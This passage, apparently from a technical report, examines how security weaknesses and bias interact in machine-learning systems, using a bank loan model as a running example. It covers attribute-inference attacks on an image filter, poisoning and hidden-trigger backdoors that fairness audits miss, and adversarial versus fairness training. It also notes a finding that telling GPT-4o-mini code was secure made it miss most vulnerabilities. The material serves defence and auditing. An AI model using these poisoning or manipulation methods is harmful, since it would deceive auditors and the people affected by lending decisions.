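Suppose the filter flags every image that scores above 0, and ordinary portraits score on average about −4.9 in one group and −5.1 in the other. It flags neither group, so an audit of its decisions finds no gap. If somebody alters all the portraits in a way that raises their scores by 5, the averages become 0.1 and −0.1, and the filter now flags a typical portrait from the first group but not from the second.

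Cerreta and Costa searched for alterations with this effect, using face photographs already labelled by group. They ran the search three times for each attribute and combined the results by a weighted vote. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Correct in single runs | Correct when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Black or White | 73–86% | 87% |
| Aged 25 or under, or older | 64–65% | 68% |
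| Male or female | 64–66% | 69% |

The results for age and sex are better than chance but too weak to infer much about any one person. The search also took around ten million queries or more, so a limit on queries per account would make it much harder. Slightly blurring, shifting or compressing the altered images lowered accuracy by about two points at most, so light processing of uploads would offer little protection.

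It is also unclear how well the attack would work for a true outsider. To decide which parts of an image to alter, Cerreta and Costa used a method that normally requires a model's gradients, which a company wouldn't reveal to customers. Anyone who has thousands of labelled faces could train their own classifier instead, so the attacker's main gain might be using another company's computers and leaving that company with the blame.

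The attack doesn't require unequal treatment either. Cerreta and Costa used the same approach to make a model trained on handwritten digits distinguish the letters A and B with 96% accuracy. That model had no demographic bias to exploit. The attack shows that a model retains information beyond its task, which is a weaker finding than showing that its decisions are biased.

The searches on ethnicity do deserve a follow-up, because in all 12 the altered photographs of White people were the ones the filter tended to call unsafe. If each search were equally likely to point in either direction, all 12 would agree about once in 2,000 tries. However, the searches all probed the same model and used altered pictures. To find out whether the filter is biased in normal use, a tester would have to compare how often it flags unaltered photographs of each group.

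### What security writers mean by bias

In March 2026, researchers in Athens found that describing code as already secure can lead language models reviewing it to overlook vulnerabilities. This is confirmation bias, psychologists' term for favouring evidence that fits an existing belief. It doesn't concern how a model treats different groups of people, so a fairness audit wouldn't detect it.

Zurkus discusses this finding in *When AI Bias Becomes a Security Bug*, an article for the organisers of the RSA security conference, alongside deepfake detectors that are less accurate for some races and genders. Only the detectors are biased in the sense of treating groups differently. If the bank's detector caught 90% of fake selfies in group A and 70% in group B, a fraudster would get three times as many fakes past it by impersonating people in group B rather than group A. An assessor who reads that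 "bias is a vulnerability" should therefore check which kind of bias the writer means before choosing a test.

### Could a fair-lending audit reveal poisoning?

In *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* (O'Reilly, 2019), Patrick Hall suggested that disparate impact analysis could also help detect poisoned data. Many banks already do this analysis to comply with fair-lending rules, so the check would take little extra work. Hall was particularly concerned about employees, consultants and contractors, who often have access to training data with little oversight.

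Monitoring fairness makes sense as a way to detect attacks on a whole group. Chan and Tong say that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the group it targets, and a gap that widens by 11 points or more should show up in a reasonably large audit. An accuracy check could miss the same attack. Hall lists a defence that removes training records if they make the model less accurate, but in the example with 200 applicants, the poisoned records didn't change accuracy.

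Other attacks would get past the audit:

| What the attacker does | Would the audit show it? | What else the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model refuse more people in group B | Yes, if the effect is large and the test data are clean | Compare the model with its previous version |
| Makes it approve the attacker and a few friends | No, too few people are involved | Score its own staff and contractors, and look for unusually good results |
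| Hides a trigger that forces an approval | No, ordinary applications don't contain the trigger | Review changes to the code, and block impossible combinations of inputs |
| Targets a group that the bank doesn't measure | No | Test more groups, including combined ones |

Hall also proposed the checks on staff, code and inputs, so he did not expect disparate impact analysis to catch everything. He suggested that fair models might resist discriminatory poisoning, but the results from Chang and colleagues point to the opposite, at least for models that have to equalise error rates.

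The audit also needs clean data. In those results, the constrained models met their fairness limits on the poisoned training records, and the large gaps appeared only on records the attacker hadn't touched. The bank should keep a set of past applications that the people who prepare training data can't edit.

A routine audit can also miss a small attack. With 1,000 applications from each group and approval rates of 60% and 45%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the gap and about 6 for a change in the gap from one quarter to the next. An attacker who made the bank refuse 30 more people per 1,000 in group B would widen the gap by only 3 points, less than either margin. A pass mark of 0.8 for the ratio of approval rates could hide a larger change, because the ratio could fall from 0.95 to 0.81 and still pass.

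The bank can avoid most of this noise by running the old and new models on the same protected applications. If the new model refuses 30 people in group B whom the old one approved, and approves nobody whom the old one refused, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison works only if the old model is clean.

A wider gap still doesn't prove an attack. The economy may have changed, or a data supplier may have made honest mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues also point out that an attacker may want a model to look unfair to discredit the organisation that uses it. In that case, an audit that reported the gap would help the attacker.

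To find the cause, the bank can retrain copies of the model, leaving out one source of records each time. Suppose the gap on the protected applications has grown from 15 to 24 points. If leaving out 2,000 records from one loan broker brings it back to 15, but leaving out 2,000 random records hardly changes it, the broker's records caused the increase. The bank would then have to check those records against payment histories to learn whether the broker falsified them.

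## Repairing one failure and measuring what happens to the other

The bank traced a wider approval gap to one broker's records by retraining copies of the model without them. It can test for a shared cause similarly, by repairing one failure and measuring the other before and after. The result is better evidence than finding both failures in the same model.

The bank should write down what each explanation predicts before it starts:

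- If one feature causes both failures, removing it should reduce both.
- If the causes are separate, repairing one failure should leave the other where it was.
- If repairing one failure makes the other worse, the two compete for something, such as the position of the decision boundary. They are then linked, but not through a shared cause.

Retraining can hide a shared cause. In the score $r + 3z$, the weight on $z$ produces a gap of 1.5 between the groups' average scores, and it lets applicants raise their scores by borrowing a phone. Suppose the bank retrains without $z$, and the new model instead uses $p$, a number derived from postcodes that averages +0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B. If the new score is $r + 1.5p$, the gap is still 1.5, but borrowing a phone no longer helps. The bank might conclude that the two failures had separate causes, although $z$ caused both in the original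 model. It should therefore also test the original model, without retraining, with $z$ set to the same value for everyone.

### How adversarial training works

The usual repair for vulnerability is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

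Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the changes an attacker may make. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Take a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any value that has moved too far, and repeat.
3. Adjust the model to lower its loss on the changed examples, keeping their correct labels.
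4. Move on to the next batch and compute new attacks on the updated model.

The search in step 2 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around an image, it reached similar losses each time. Even their best CIFAR-10 network classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

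For a linear model, step 2 has an exact solution. If applicants can change only $z$, by up to 0.1, the worst change lowers the score of someone who would repay by $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and raises the score of someone who would default by the same amount. The algorithm can reduce these shifts by giving $z$ less weight, but giving a verified postcode less weight would not reduce them, because applicants cannot change it. Adversarial training therefore tests for a shared cause only among the inputs that the simulated attacker may change.

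### Wider gaps between classes

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Class | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, adversarial training | Errors under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
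| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Without an attack, the gap in error rates between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, although the network made about six times as many errors on cats as on cars after either kind of training. Under attack, the ordinary network had equal error rates across the classes only because it got every image wrong.

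Cats and dogs were already the hardest classes before the repair. Shah and colleagues found that cats were the least robust class in most of the hardened models they tested. They suspect that the data cause this pattern, not the training method.

These are again gaps between classes, not between groups of people, and one kind of gap can widen without the other. Suppose adversarial training of the bank's loan model doubles the share of creditworthy applicants it refuses, from 10% to 20%, in both groups. The model now makes more errors on creditworthy applicants, but the equal opportunity difference is still zero because both groups are refused at the same rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that a hardened face system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they did not test this.

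### Two repairs that move the boundary in opposite directions

Xu and colleagues explain the wider gaps using a model of two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a feature averages −2 in a compact class and +2 in a spread-out class, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If both classes are equally common and follow bell curves, the boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34. Adversarial training treats each example as if it had already moved towards the other class. If an attack can shift the feature by up to 0.5, the best boundary is at −0.08, further from the compact class. This reduces errors in the compact class but adds errors in the spread-out class, which already had more.

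Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study the opposite repair with nearly the same example in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They treat the two classes as the groups and require equal error rates, which puts the boundary at −0.67.

| Boundary chosen for | Position | Errors, compact group | Errors, spread-out group | Average errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ordinary errors | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
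| Fewest errors under attack | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| Equal errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

The fairness repair moves the boundary into the crowded part of the compact group, where a small change can flip many people's results. Tran and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the equal-error boundary is on average closer to people's data than any other boundary between the two averages. The repair also creates a new inequality. The two groups have equal error rates without an attack, but under attack the rates are 20.2% in the compact group and 13.9% in the other.

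To see whether this also happens in neural networks, they added a fairness penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) + \lambda \sum_a \big|\mathcal{L}(D_a) - \mathcal{L}(D)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(D)$ is the average loss for everyone, $\mathcal{L}(D_a)$ is the average for group $a$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On UTKFace photographs, stronger penalties narrowed the gaps in accuracy but increased errors overall and brought the boundary closer. Attacks also flipped more of the correct results, by up to 9% compared with ordinary networks. The attacks are better evidence than the distances, which Tran and colleagues estimated from how far apart a network's two highest output probabilities were. A network that simply became less confident would look closer to its boundary on that measure.

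In networks trained for fairness and robustness together, the two repairs still worked against each other. Larger simulated attacks moved the decision boundary away from the data, and stronger fairness penalties moved it back. Part of the conflict came from the loss function. Common loss functions assign huge losses to people whom the model gets badly wrong, so a few such people can move the boundary a long way. A "ramp loss", which caps each person's loss at 1, made the fair networks less vulnerable to attack.

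The bank's fairness repair may not have this effect, because Tran and colleagues equalise overall error rates, a different goal from demographic parity or equal opportunity. Their proofs also treat a person's group and the correct answer as the same thing.

In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) reviews harmful side effects in both directions and argues that researchers should stop improving one property in isolation. He acknowledges that helpful interactions exist but chose to focus on harmful ones, so a bank can't use his review to estimate how often to expect harm.

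### When robustness increases reliance on shortcuts

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that a more robust model can use shortcut features more, depending on how the attacker is limited. If these features are a cause of vulnerability, we might expect a more robust model to use them less.

Suppose two inputs to a model, a real signal and a shortcut, usually have the same value. A model with a weight of 2 on the signal and 0 on the shortcut then gives about the same scores as a model with a weight of 1 on each. If an attacker can move the inputs by a total straight-line distance of at most 0.1, the score can change by 0.2 in the first model but only 0.14 in the second, because the attacker has to divide the change between the two inputs. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses the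 shortcut.

If the attacker can instead move every input by 0.1, both scores can move by 0.2 and the shortcut offers no protection. But if the shortcut's values are ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 is enough to use it, and the attacker can move the score by only 0.11.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained image networks, 10 trained with a total limit and 10 with a limit per pixel. In one test, they measured how much accuracy fell when objects appeared on backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for 9 of the networks with a total limit and 5 of those with a limit per pixel. One network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

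Another test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the bird matched its background. The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched pictures was wider than in ordinary networks for all ten networks with a total limit and for six of the ten with a limit per pixel. The mismatched pictures resemble an under-represented group whose members don't fit the majority's pattern.

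A shortcut can make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint helped to predict the class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the same pattern held in the test images. This contradicts the simplest version of the shared-cause view, in which every shortcut is also a security weakness. Similarly, the bank's retrained model relies on postcode, which introduces bias but is hard for an applicant to change.

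Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when the two failures increase or decrease together. They trained a linear classifier, altered the training examples to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the altered examples. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in training, did not predict it.

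The results depended on how often the shortcut matched the label in training and on how easily each feature separated the classes. With a standard deviation of 1, a feature that averages −2 in one class and +2 in the other separates them much better than one that averages −0.5 and +0.5.

| Attacker's limit | Training data | Likely effect on reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Total or per input | Shortcut nearly always matches the label and separates the classes better than the real signal | Rises |
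| Per input | Shortcut matches the label only moderately often | Can fall |
| Per input | Shortcut nearly always matches the label, but the real signal separates the classes better | Can fall |

With a total limit, Wang and colleagues found no consistent conditions under which reliance fell. Full adversarial training gave similar results to the two-stage version. But all the data were artificial, with only two features, and they say that separability is hard to measure in real data. The bank therefore can't use these conditions to predict what will happen to its own model.

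### Attacks that widen the gap

Attacks can also change the size of a group gap. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, give an example from CelebA in which tiny changes to photographs widened the gap in true positive rates between younger and older people from 3 to 86 percentage points. (The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model identifies as such. For the bank, it is the approval rate among people who would repay.)

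An attacker who wants to widen the bank's approval gap would raise scores in group A and lower them in group B. An attacker who only wants to cause errors would lower the scores of people who would repay and raise those of people who would default. The two attacks move scores in the same direction for group A's defaulters and group B's repayers, and in opposite directions for everyone else.

Training against errors therefore directly protects the first set of people against both attacks. For some of the others, Chai and Wang prove limits on an attack's effect, provided that the model's slopes change smoothly. These limits are tight only if similar people exist in both groups. Chai and Wang conclude that resistance to one kind of attack helps against the other. This doesn't contradict what Tran and colleagues found, because the two papers measure different things. A model can prevent an attacker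 from widening a gap and still have a large gap when nobody is attacking.

### The Rivas and Frank experiment

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) measured the gap with and without an attack. They used 45,222 records from the Adult Income dataset to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The models did not take sex as an input, but the researchers used it to compare results for men and women.

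They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a parity budget. The budget limits the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities, written $q$, by requiring

$$q^2 \le \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.015$, the budget allows a gap in probabilities of at most about 12 percentage points. When the model exceeds the budget, the algorithm increases the penalty for doing so. The budget applies to probabilities on attacked training examples, so it doesn't guarantee any particular gap in the final yes-or-no predictions.

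The table shows results for the logistic regression, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and on everyone else, so guessing gives 50%. A positive gap means men have the higher rate.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, no attack | 76.45% | 74.02% | 69.14% |
| Balanced accuracy, under attack | 64.12% | 71.88% | 67.30% |
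| Demographic parity difference, no attack | 18.95 points | 18.48 points | 9.13 points |
| Demographic parity difference, under attack | 23.85 points | 19.18 points | 9.17 points |
| Equal opportunity difference, no attack | 12.21 points | 17.32 points | −2.97 points |

With ordinary training, the attack widened the demographic parity difference by 4.91 points. Adversarial training cut this increase to 0.70 points, which agrees with Chai and Wang, but barely changed the gap without an attack. For the neural network, it also cut the increase under attack, from 5.58 to 0.58 points, while the gap without an attack went from 18.64 to 18.30.

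The security repair hardly changed bias as measured by demographic parity, but it widened the equal opportunity difference in the logistic regression by about 5 points. That model identified 40.2% of high-earning women after the repair, down from 49.4%, and 57.6% of high-earning men, down from 61.6%. This may not be a general effect, because results varied a lot between runs and the difference widened by less than 1 point in the neural network.

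#### What the parity budget did

The budget roughly halved the demographic parity difference in both models, mainly by giving men fewer favourable predictions. In the logistic regression, the rate of favourable predictions fell from 24.9% to 16.5% for men and rose from 6.4% to 7.3% for women, so the drop for men accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement.

It also reversed which group had the higher true positive rate. Before the budget, the model identified 57.6% of high-earning men and 40.2% of high-earning women. Afterwards it identified 41.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women. In the neural network, the difference went from 8.74 points in men's favour to 8.70 points in women's favour.

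Under attack, tightening the budget $\tau$ from 0.025 to 0.005 reduced the logistic regression's demographic parity difference from 15.37 to 0.25 points, but moved the equal opportunity difference from +9.76 to −19.87. Balanced accuracy fell from 70.67% to 58.98%, below that of the ordinary model under the same attack.

Rivas and Frank's theorem explains why one gap can close while the other reverses. Let $\pi$ be the share of a group who merit a favourable decision, TPR the approval rate among those people, and FPR the approval rate among everyone else in the group. Write DPD for the demographic parity difference and EOD for the equal opportunity difference. Then

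$$\text{DPD} = \pi_A \, \text{EOD} + (1-\pi_A)(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) + (\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B).$$

For the bank's 200 applicants, this gives

$$0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times (0.15 - 0.20) + 0.1 \times (0.70 - 0.20) = 0.15,$$

the same 15 points as before. The three terms can offset one another, so a demographic parity difference of zero tells the bank nothing about the equal opportunity difference. In an extreme case, half of each group would repay, and the bank approves exactly the repayers in group A and exactly the defaulters in group B. Both approval rates are 50%, but the equal opportunity difference is 100 points.

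The theorem also states when the equal opportunity difference changes sign. If group A starts ahead by $e$, group B overtakes it exactly when the change in B's true positive rate exceeds the change in A's by more than $e$. In the logistic regression, women's rate rose by 4.54 points and men's fell by 15.75, a relative shift of about 20.3 points, which is more than the initial gap of 17.32. This condition is arithmetic, so it would hold for any reversal. An auditor can use it to see which group's rate moved, but not why the training algorithm moved it.

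#### How far the results go

Three runs are too few to say at which budget the reversal happens. At $\tau = 0.015$ under attack, two of the three logistic regressions favoured women and one still favoured men.

The attacks could change only six numeric fields: age, the record's survey weight, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Nobody can change their age or survey weight to get a better result, and the attacks could alter someone's years of education without changing their recorded qualification. The attacks therefore test the model's mathematics more than they simulate realistic fraud.

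The attack also left relationship and marital status unchanged, although the values "husband" and "wife" largely reveal a person's sex. Adversarial training therefore did not directly push the model to rely on these fields less. The demographic parity difference barely changed, which is evidence against a shared cause among the six numeric fields, but it does not show whether a fixed field would cause both failures if an attacker could change it.

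The simulated attack in training was also weak. Its ten steps of 0.01 standard deviations could move a field by at most 0.10, while the final test allowed up to 0.30. Training against a stronger attack might have changed the gap more.

Adding the parity budget to adversarial training slightly lowered the share of correct predictions that the attack flipped, from 2.37% to 1.94% in the logistic regression and from 3.30% to 3.03% in the neural network. Tran and colleagues found the opposite. But the experiment included no model with the parity budget alone, so it doesn't show what a fairness repair would do to an unprotected model.

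### A retest for the bank

The bank needs to test four versions of its loan model: one without repairs, one with only the security repair, one with only the fairness repair, and one with both.

1. **Choose the measures in advance.** The bank should fix the test applications, the changes an attacker may make, and the smallest difference that would count as a result. It should include both approval gaps, since Rivas and Frank's repairs affected them differently.

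2. **Neutralise the suspected feature without retraining.** The tester gives every applicant the same $z$ and repeats both measurements. For comparison, the tester does the same with another input that has a similar influence on scores. If both failures fall about as much for the other input, $z$ is nothing special.

3. **Train all four versions with equal care.** *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat methods designed for fairness. It also found that RandAug, a method of randomly altering training images that nobody designed to reduce bias, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. An improvement in both failures may therefore come from better training in general.

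4. **Repeat the training several times.** In Rivas and Frank's logistic regressions, the equal opportunity difference typically varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. With three independent runs of each version, a difference of less than about 7 points between two averages could easily be chance. With 20 runs, the limit is about 3 points. Using the same data splits for every version should reduce the noise further.

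5. **Check that each repair worked.** The tester should compute new attacks on each repaired model. Rivas and Frank also trained a neural network on attacks prepared in advance against an ordinary model, and its balanced accuracy fell to 4.45% when they attacked it directly, compared with 74.20% for proper adversarial training.

6. **Compare the versions at the same total number of approvals.** A model that refuses nearly everyone has a small approval gap and few wrongful approvals for an attacker to exploit. The tester should adjust each version's cutoff until the totals match, then report approval rates by group, both among people who would repay and among those who would default.

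A simple fairness repair is to give some training records more weight. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, uses weights proportional to

$$\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

for a record from group $g$ with outcome $y$. If the bank's 200 applicants were its training data, each repayer in group B would get a weight of $0.5 \times 0.55 / 0.25 = 1.1$ and each repayer in group A about 0.92. After weighting, repayment would be equally common in both groups.

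The same audit shows how to check a more complicated repair, in which a second model tries to identify each student's group from the main model's internal features while the main model learns features that prevent this. With the repair at full strength, the second model did almost no better than chance. When the audit weakened the repair, the second model could learn the groups for some of the main models, which made it less likely that a programming error had caused the earlier failure.

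The table gives likely explanations for what the bank may find.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralising $z$ reduces both failures, and neutralising a comparable input doesn't | $z$ is a shared cause | Whether the result holds on new applications |
| The security repair works, and bias stays the same | Separate causes, or retraining replaced $z$ with something harder to change | Inputs that gained weight |
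| The security repair works, and bias increases | The model relies more on a hard-to-change shortcut, or the boundary moved | Weights, and errors by group and outcome |
| The fairness repair works, and attacks succeed more often | The boundary moved closer to many applicants | Cheapest successful change in each group |
| The gap under attack shrinks, but the ordinary gap doesn't | The repair stops attackers from widening a gap with another cause | Labels, records and fields the attack can't change |
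| Both failures shrink, and so do approvals | The model refuses more people | Results at the same number of approvals |
| Neither failure changes | The repair failed, or the tester chose the wrong feature | Whether the repair changed the model as intended |

Real results may well match more than one row. Suppose the original model has an approval gap of 15 points, and easy changes such as borrowing a phone would flip 124 refusals. Neutralising $z$ reduces the gap to 9 points and the flipped refusals to 10, while neutralising a comparable input hardly changes either. So $z$ causes most of the vulnerability and about 6 points of the gap. After the bank retrains without $z$, easy changes flip only 12 refusals, but the gap is back to 14 points. The bank should then find which input gained weight and neutralise it too. The 9 points that remained after neutralising $z$ need a separate explanation,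 such as missing repayment records.

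## Deciding who assesses, records and reports both failures

Suppose one team at the bank defends its systems against attackers and another checks its lending for discrimination. After the bank retrained its loan model without $z$, the security team would find that easy changes now reverse few refusals, record the repair as successful and close the case. The fair-lending team would see that the approval gap had hardly changed and conclude that $z$ had little to do with it. Only someone who saw all the results, including those for the original model with $z$ neutralised, would suspect that another input had taken its place.

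### From a shared list to shared testing

Several proposals to handle the two failures together came from people who work on security. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wrote one of the earliest, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), for Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, after more than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years. It lists 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and 6 unintentional ones, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Microsoft then built the list into its software development process, and its security staff got a table for rating the severity of each new kind of attack.

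Bias is not one of the 17 entries. The closest is incomplete testing, under which the bank could file a high false match rate that nobody had measured. A loan model that accurately predicts a biased label would be harder to classify, although it fits the general definition of an unintentional failure, which is a formally correct but unsafe result.

Like biased decisions, seven of the 11 attacks on the list involve no unauthorised access in the usual sense. An impostor who submits an altered selfie uses the bank's app just as a customer would, so a log of break-ins would include neither that attack nor a biased decision.

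The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, held a workshop on the link between security research and bias research. The workshop brought together software security practitioners, AI developers and people who study the ethics of AI. It covered harm from attacks, bugs and using a system for the wrong purpose. It aimed to widen the discussion and did not set out a testing procedure.

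Security, privacy, safety and fairness are all essential where machine learning directly affects people, according to the summary of Birhanu Eshete's essay *Making Machine Learning Trustworthy* (*Science*, 2021) on the web page *Threats to Machine Learning*. That is a reason to test for both security weaknesses and bias, whether or not they share a cause.

Zurkus reports that Paul Vann, chief executive of Validia, argued at the 2026 RSAC security conference that bias should be discussed alongside vulnerabilities, because a biased security tool has predictable gaps that attackers find. On this view, teams should test for bias continually, as they test code for bugs: before launch, during "shadow deployment", when a model runs on live data without its output being used, and after launch.

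Such gaps can be very large. In the Athens experiments on code review that Zurkus cites, telling GPT-4o-mini that a vulnerable file was already secure cut its detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%. But Vann's argument covers only errors that help an attacker. A high false match rate in group B helps impostors, but no attacker gains when the loan model refuses a creditworthy person in group B. A security team that ranked problems by how easily attackers could exploit them would rank these wrongful refusals last.

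### Why an AI weakness may resemble bias

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case for cooperation. It draws on a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, and describes four ways in which weaknesses in AI differ from ordinary software flaws. Each difference also applies, at least partly, to the bank's biased loan model.

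First, they have different origins. A programmer's mistake might let customers see each other's statements, and another programmer can find the faulty line. A weakness in a model comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the algorithm, which is hard to predict before training. For example, the weight of 3 on $z$ came from training, and nobody at the bank chose it.

The second is how hard they are to repair. Correcting the faulty line of code removes the software flaw, but repairing a model may require expensive retraining that makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no complete repair exists. Musser and colleagues therefore expect organisations to keep some systems running with known weaknesses and to limit the damage in other ways.

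Weaknesses in AI can also be short-lived or local. If the bank retrains its model every month, an attack that worked in March may fail in April, and the approval gap may change too. People also disagree about what counts as a weakness. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which a person may wear to fool face recognition or because it is sunny. With bias, they disagree about which measure to use.

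Several workshop participants concluded that AI vulnerabilities may in some ways resemble algorithmic bias more than traditional software flaws. Musser and colleagues recommend that security researchers consult people who work on bias, because those people have long studied how poor data and design decisions cause harm.

The comparison works less well for bias that comes from a setting or from outside the model. The bank can change its match threshold in minutes, and it can obtain missing repayment records. The resemblance is also in how the two failures are managed. Both can be hard to patch for unrelated reasons, so this is not evidence that they share a cause.

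Workshop participants thought that existing cybersecurity processes could handle AI vulnerabilities if organisations extended them and trained their staff, and they did not call for a new joint process either. The existing processes include a public catalogue of known flaws, a scoring system for their severity, and rules for telling a supplier about a flaw before making it public. A bank could follow this approach by keeping its security team responsible for handling attacks and asking the fair-lending team to advise.

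### Twitter's bounty for bias

Many companies run "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In 2021, Twitter tried the same approach for bias. The company had found that its model for cropping pictures was biased by gender and race. It published the model and the code, and invited anyone to look for further harms between 30 July and 6 August (Twitter, 2021). One of the four judges, Patrick Hall, had earlier suggested using fair-lending tests to detect poisoned data.

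The scoring rules covered both failures. According to The Verge's *Twitter will pay hackers to find biases in its automatic image crops*, participants could earn points for unintentional harms, where a well-meaning user posts an ordinary picture, and for intentional ones, where somebody designs a picture to exploit the cropping. The score also depended on the type of harm, how serious it was and how many people it affected. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) reports that these rules were the hardest part for the organisers to write, because they could find little earlier work that listed individual harms and gave each a value.

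Twitter awarded five main prizes, which it describes in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*:

- The winner compared altered versions of faces and found that the model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones.
- The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely chose people with white hair as the focus of a group picture. It also examined group photographs that included people with disabilities.
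- The third found that the model favoured English over Arabic script in memes.
- The prize for innovation went to an entry about the model's preference for emojis with lighter skin.
- The prize for the most generalisable entry went to an attack. Adding a simple border around a picture prevented the model from cropping it.

In one week, entrants in a single Twitter contest with one set of rules found both bias and a way to manipulate the model. But these findings came from different entries, and none of the five, as Twitter describes them, traced both problems to the same feature. Twitter held no separate contests for comparison, so the results can't show whether a joint contest finds more problems than separate ones.

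Twitter kept the bias contest separate from its security work. The security department didn't run it, and the company would have closed any bias report sent to its regular security bounty as "not applicable". The winner got $3,500, whereas a flaw that let someone take over an account usually earned $7,700, according to The Verge. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but objected that the cropping model was less important than the ones that choose posts and advertisements.

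Later bias bounties also came from outside corporate security teams. The group Bias Buccaneers enlisted companies including Microsoft and Twitter for its first contest and planned at least two more for 2023, according to the OECD OPSI, which collects examples of public-sector innovation. Humane Intelligence, a group that organises public tests of AI, announced ten bounties and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first.

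### Where someone can report a flaw now

An outsider who finds a flaw in a supplier's model often has nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 40% ran a bug bounty, but 36% had no public reporting channel, and only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Among sellers of data science and machine-learning platforms, which a bank might use to build a loan model, 68% had no public channel.

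The policies that do mention AI weaknesses accept reports more often when the weakness resembles an attack. Six of the seven that mentioned data poisoning accepted reports of it, and four of the five that mentioned adversarial examples accepted reports of those. Harmful output was in scope in 10 policies and out of scope in 12. Piao and colleagues do not include unequal treatment of groups among their 17 types of weakness, although they mention that some companies offered rewards for reports of bias in 2024.

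Companies commonly reject reports because the model behaved as expected, the report shows no effect on security, or nobody can reproduce the result consistently. They could reject a report from a group B applicant whom the bank wrongly refused for all three reasons. The model did what its training led it to do, nobody broke into an account, and one refusal doesn't demonstrate a gap between groups.

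Public databases cover a broader range of failures. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) began with a classification of three main branches: security, ethics and performance. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* presents this classification by effect for auditors and by development stage for developers. According to AVID's *Database*, a "report" records one occurrence with evidence, while a "vulnerability" is a failure that recurs. However, AVID now concentrates on general-purpose AI such as language models, and treats records from before 2025 as legacy entries. The bank's face network and loan model would probably fall outside its current scope.

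The AI Incident Database accepts reports about any AI system, and Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it up to December 2024. Musser and colleagues point out that it relies on public reports and mostly contains malfunctions and misuse, not deliberate manipulation. If a bank quietly blocked an impostor, the attempt would probably not appear in it. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found no trusted forum where companies could privately share information about such attempts.

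Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, designed a reporting form for both failures. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition, which builds on earlier work by Longpre and others in 2025, doesn't require an attacker. The form sorts reports by asking early on whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it with bad intent. The bank's problems would give different answers:

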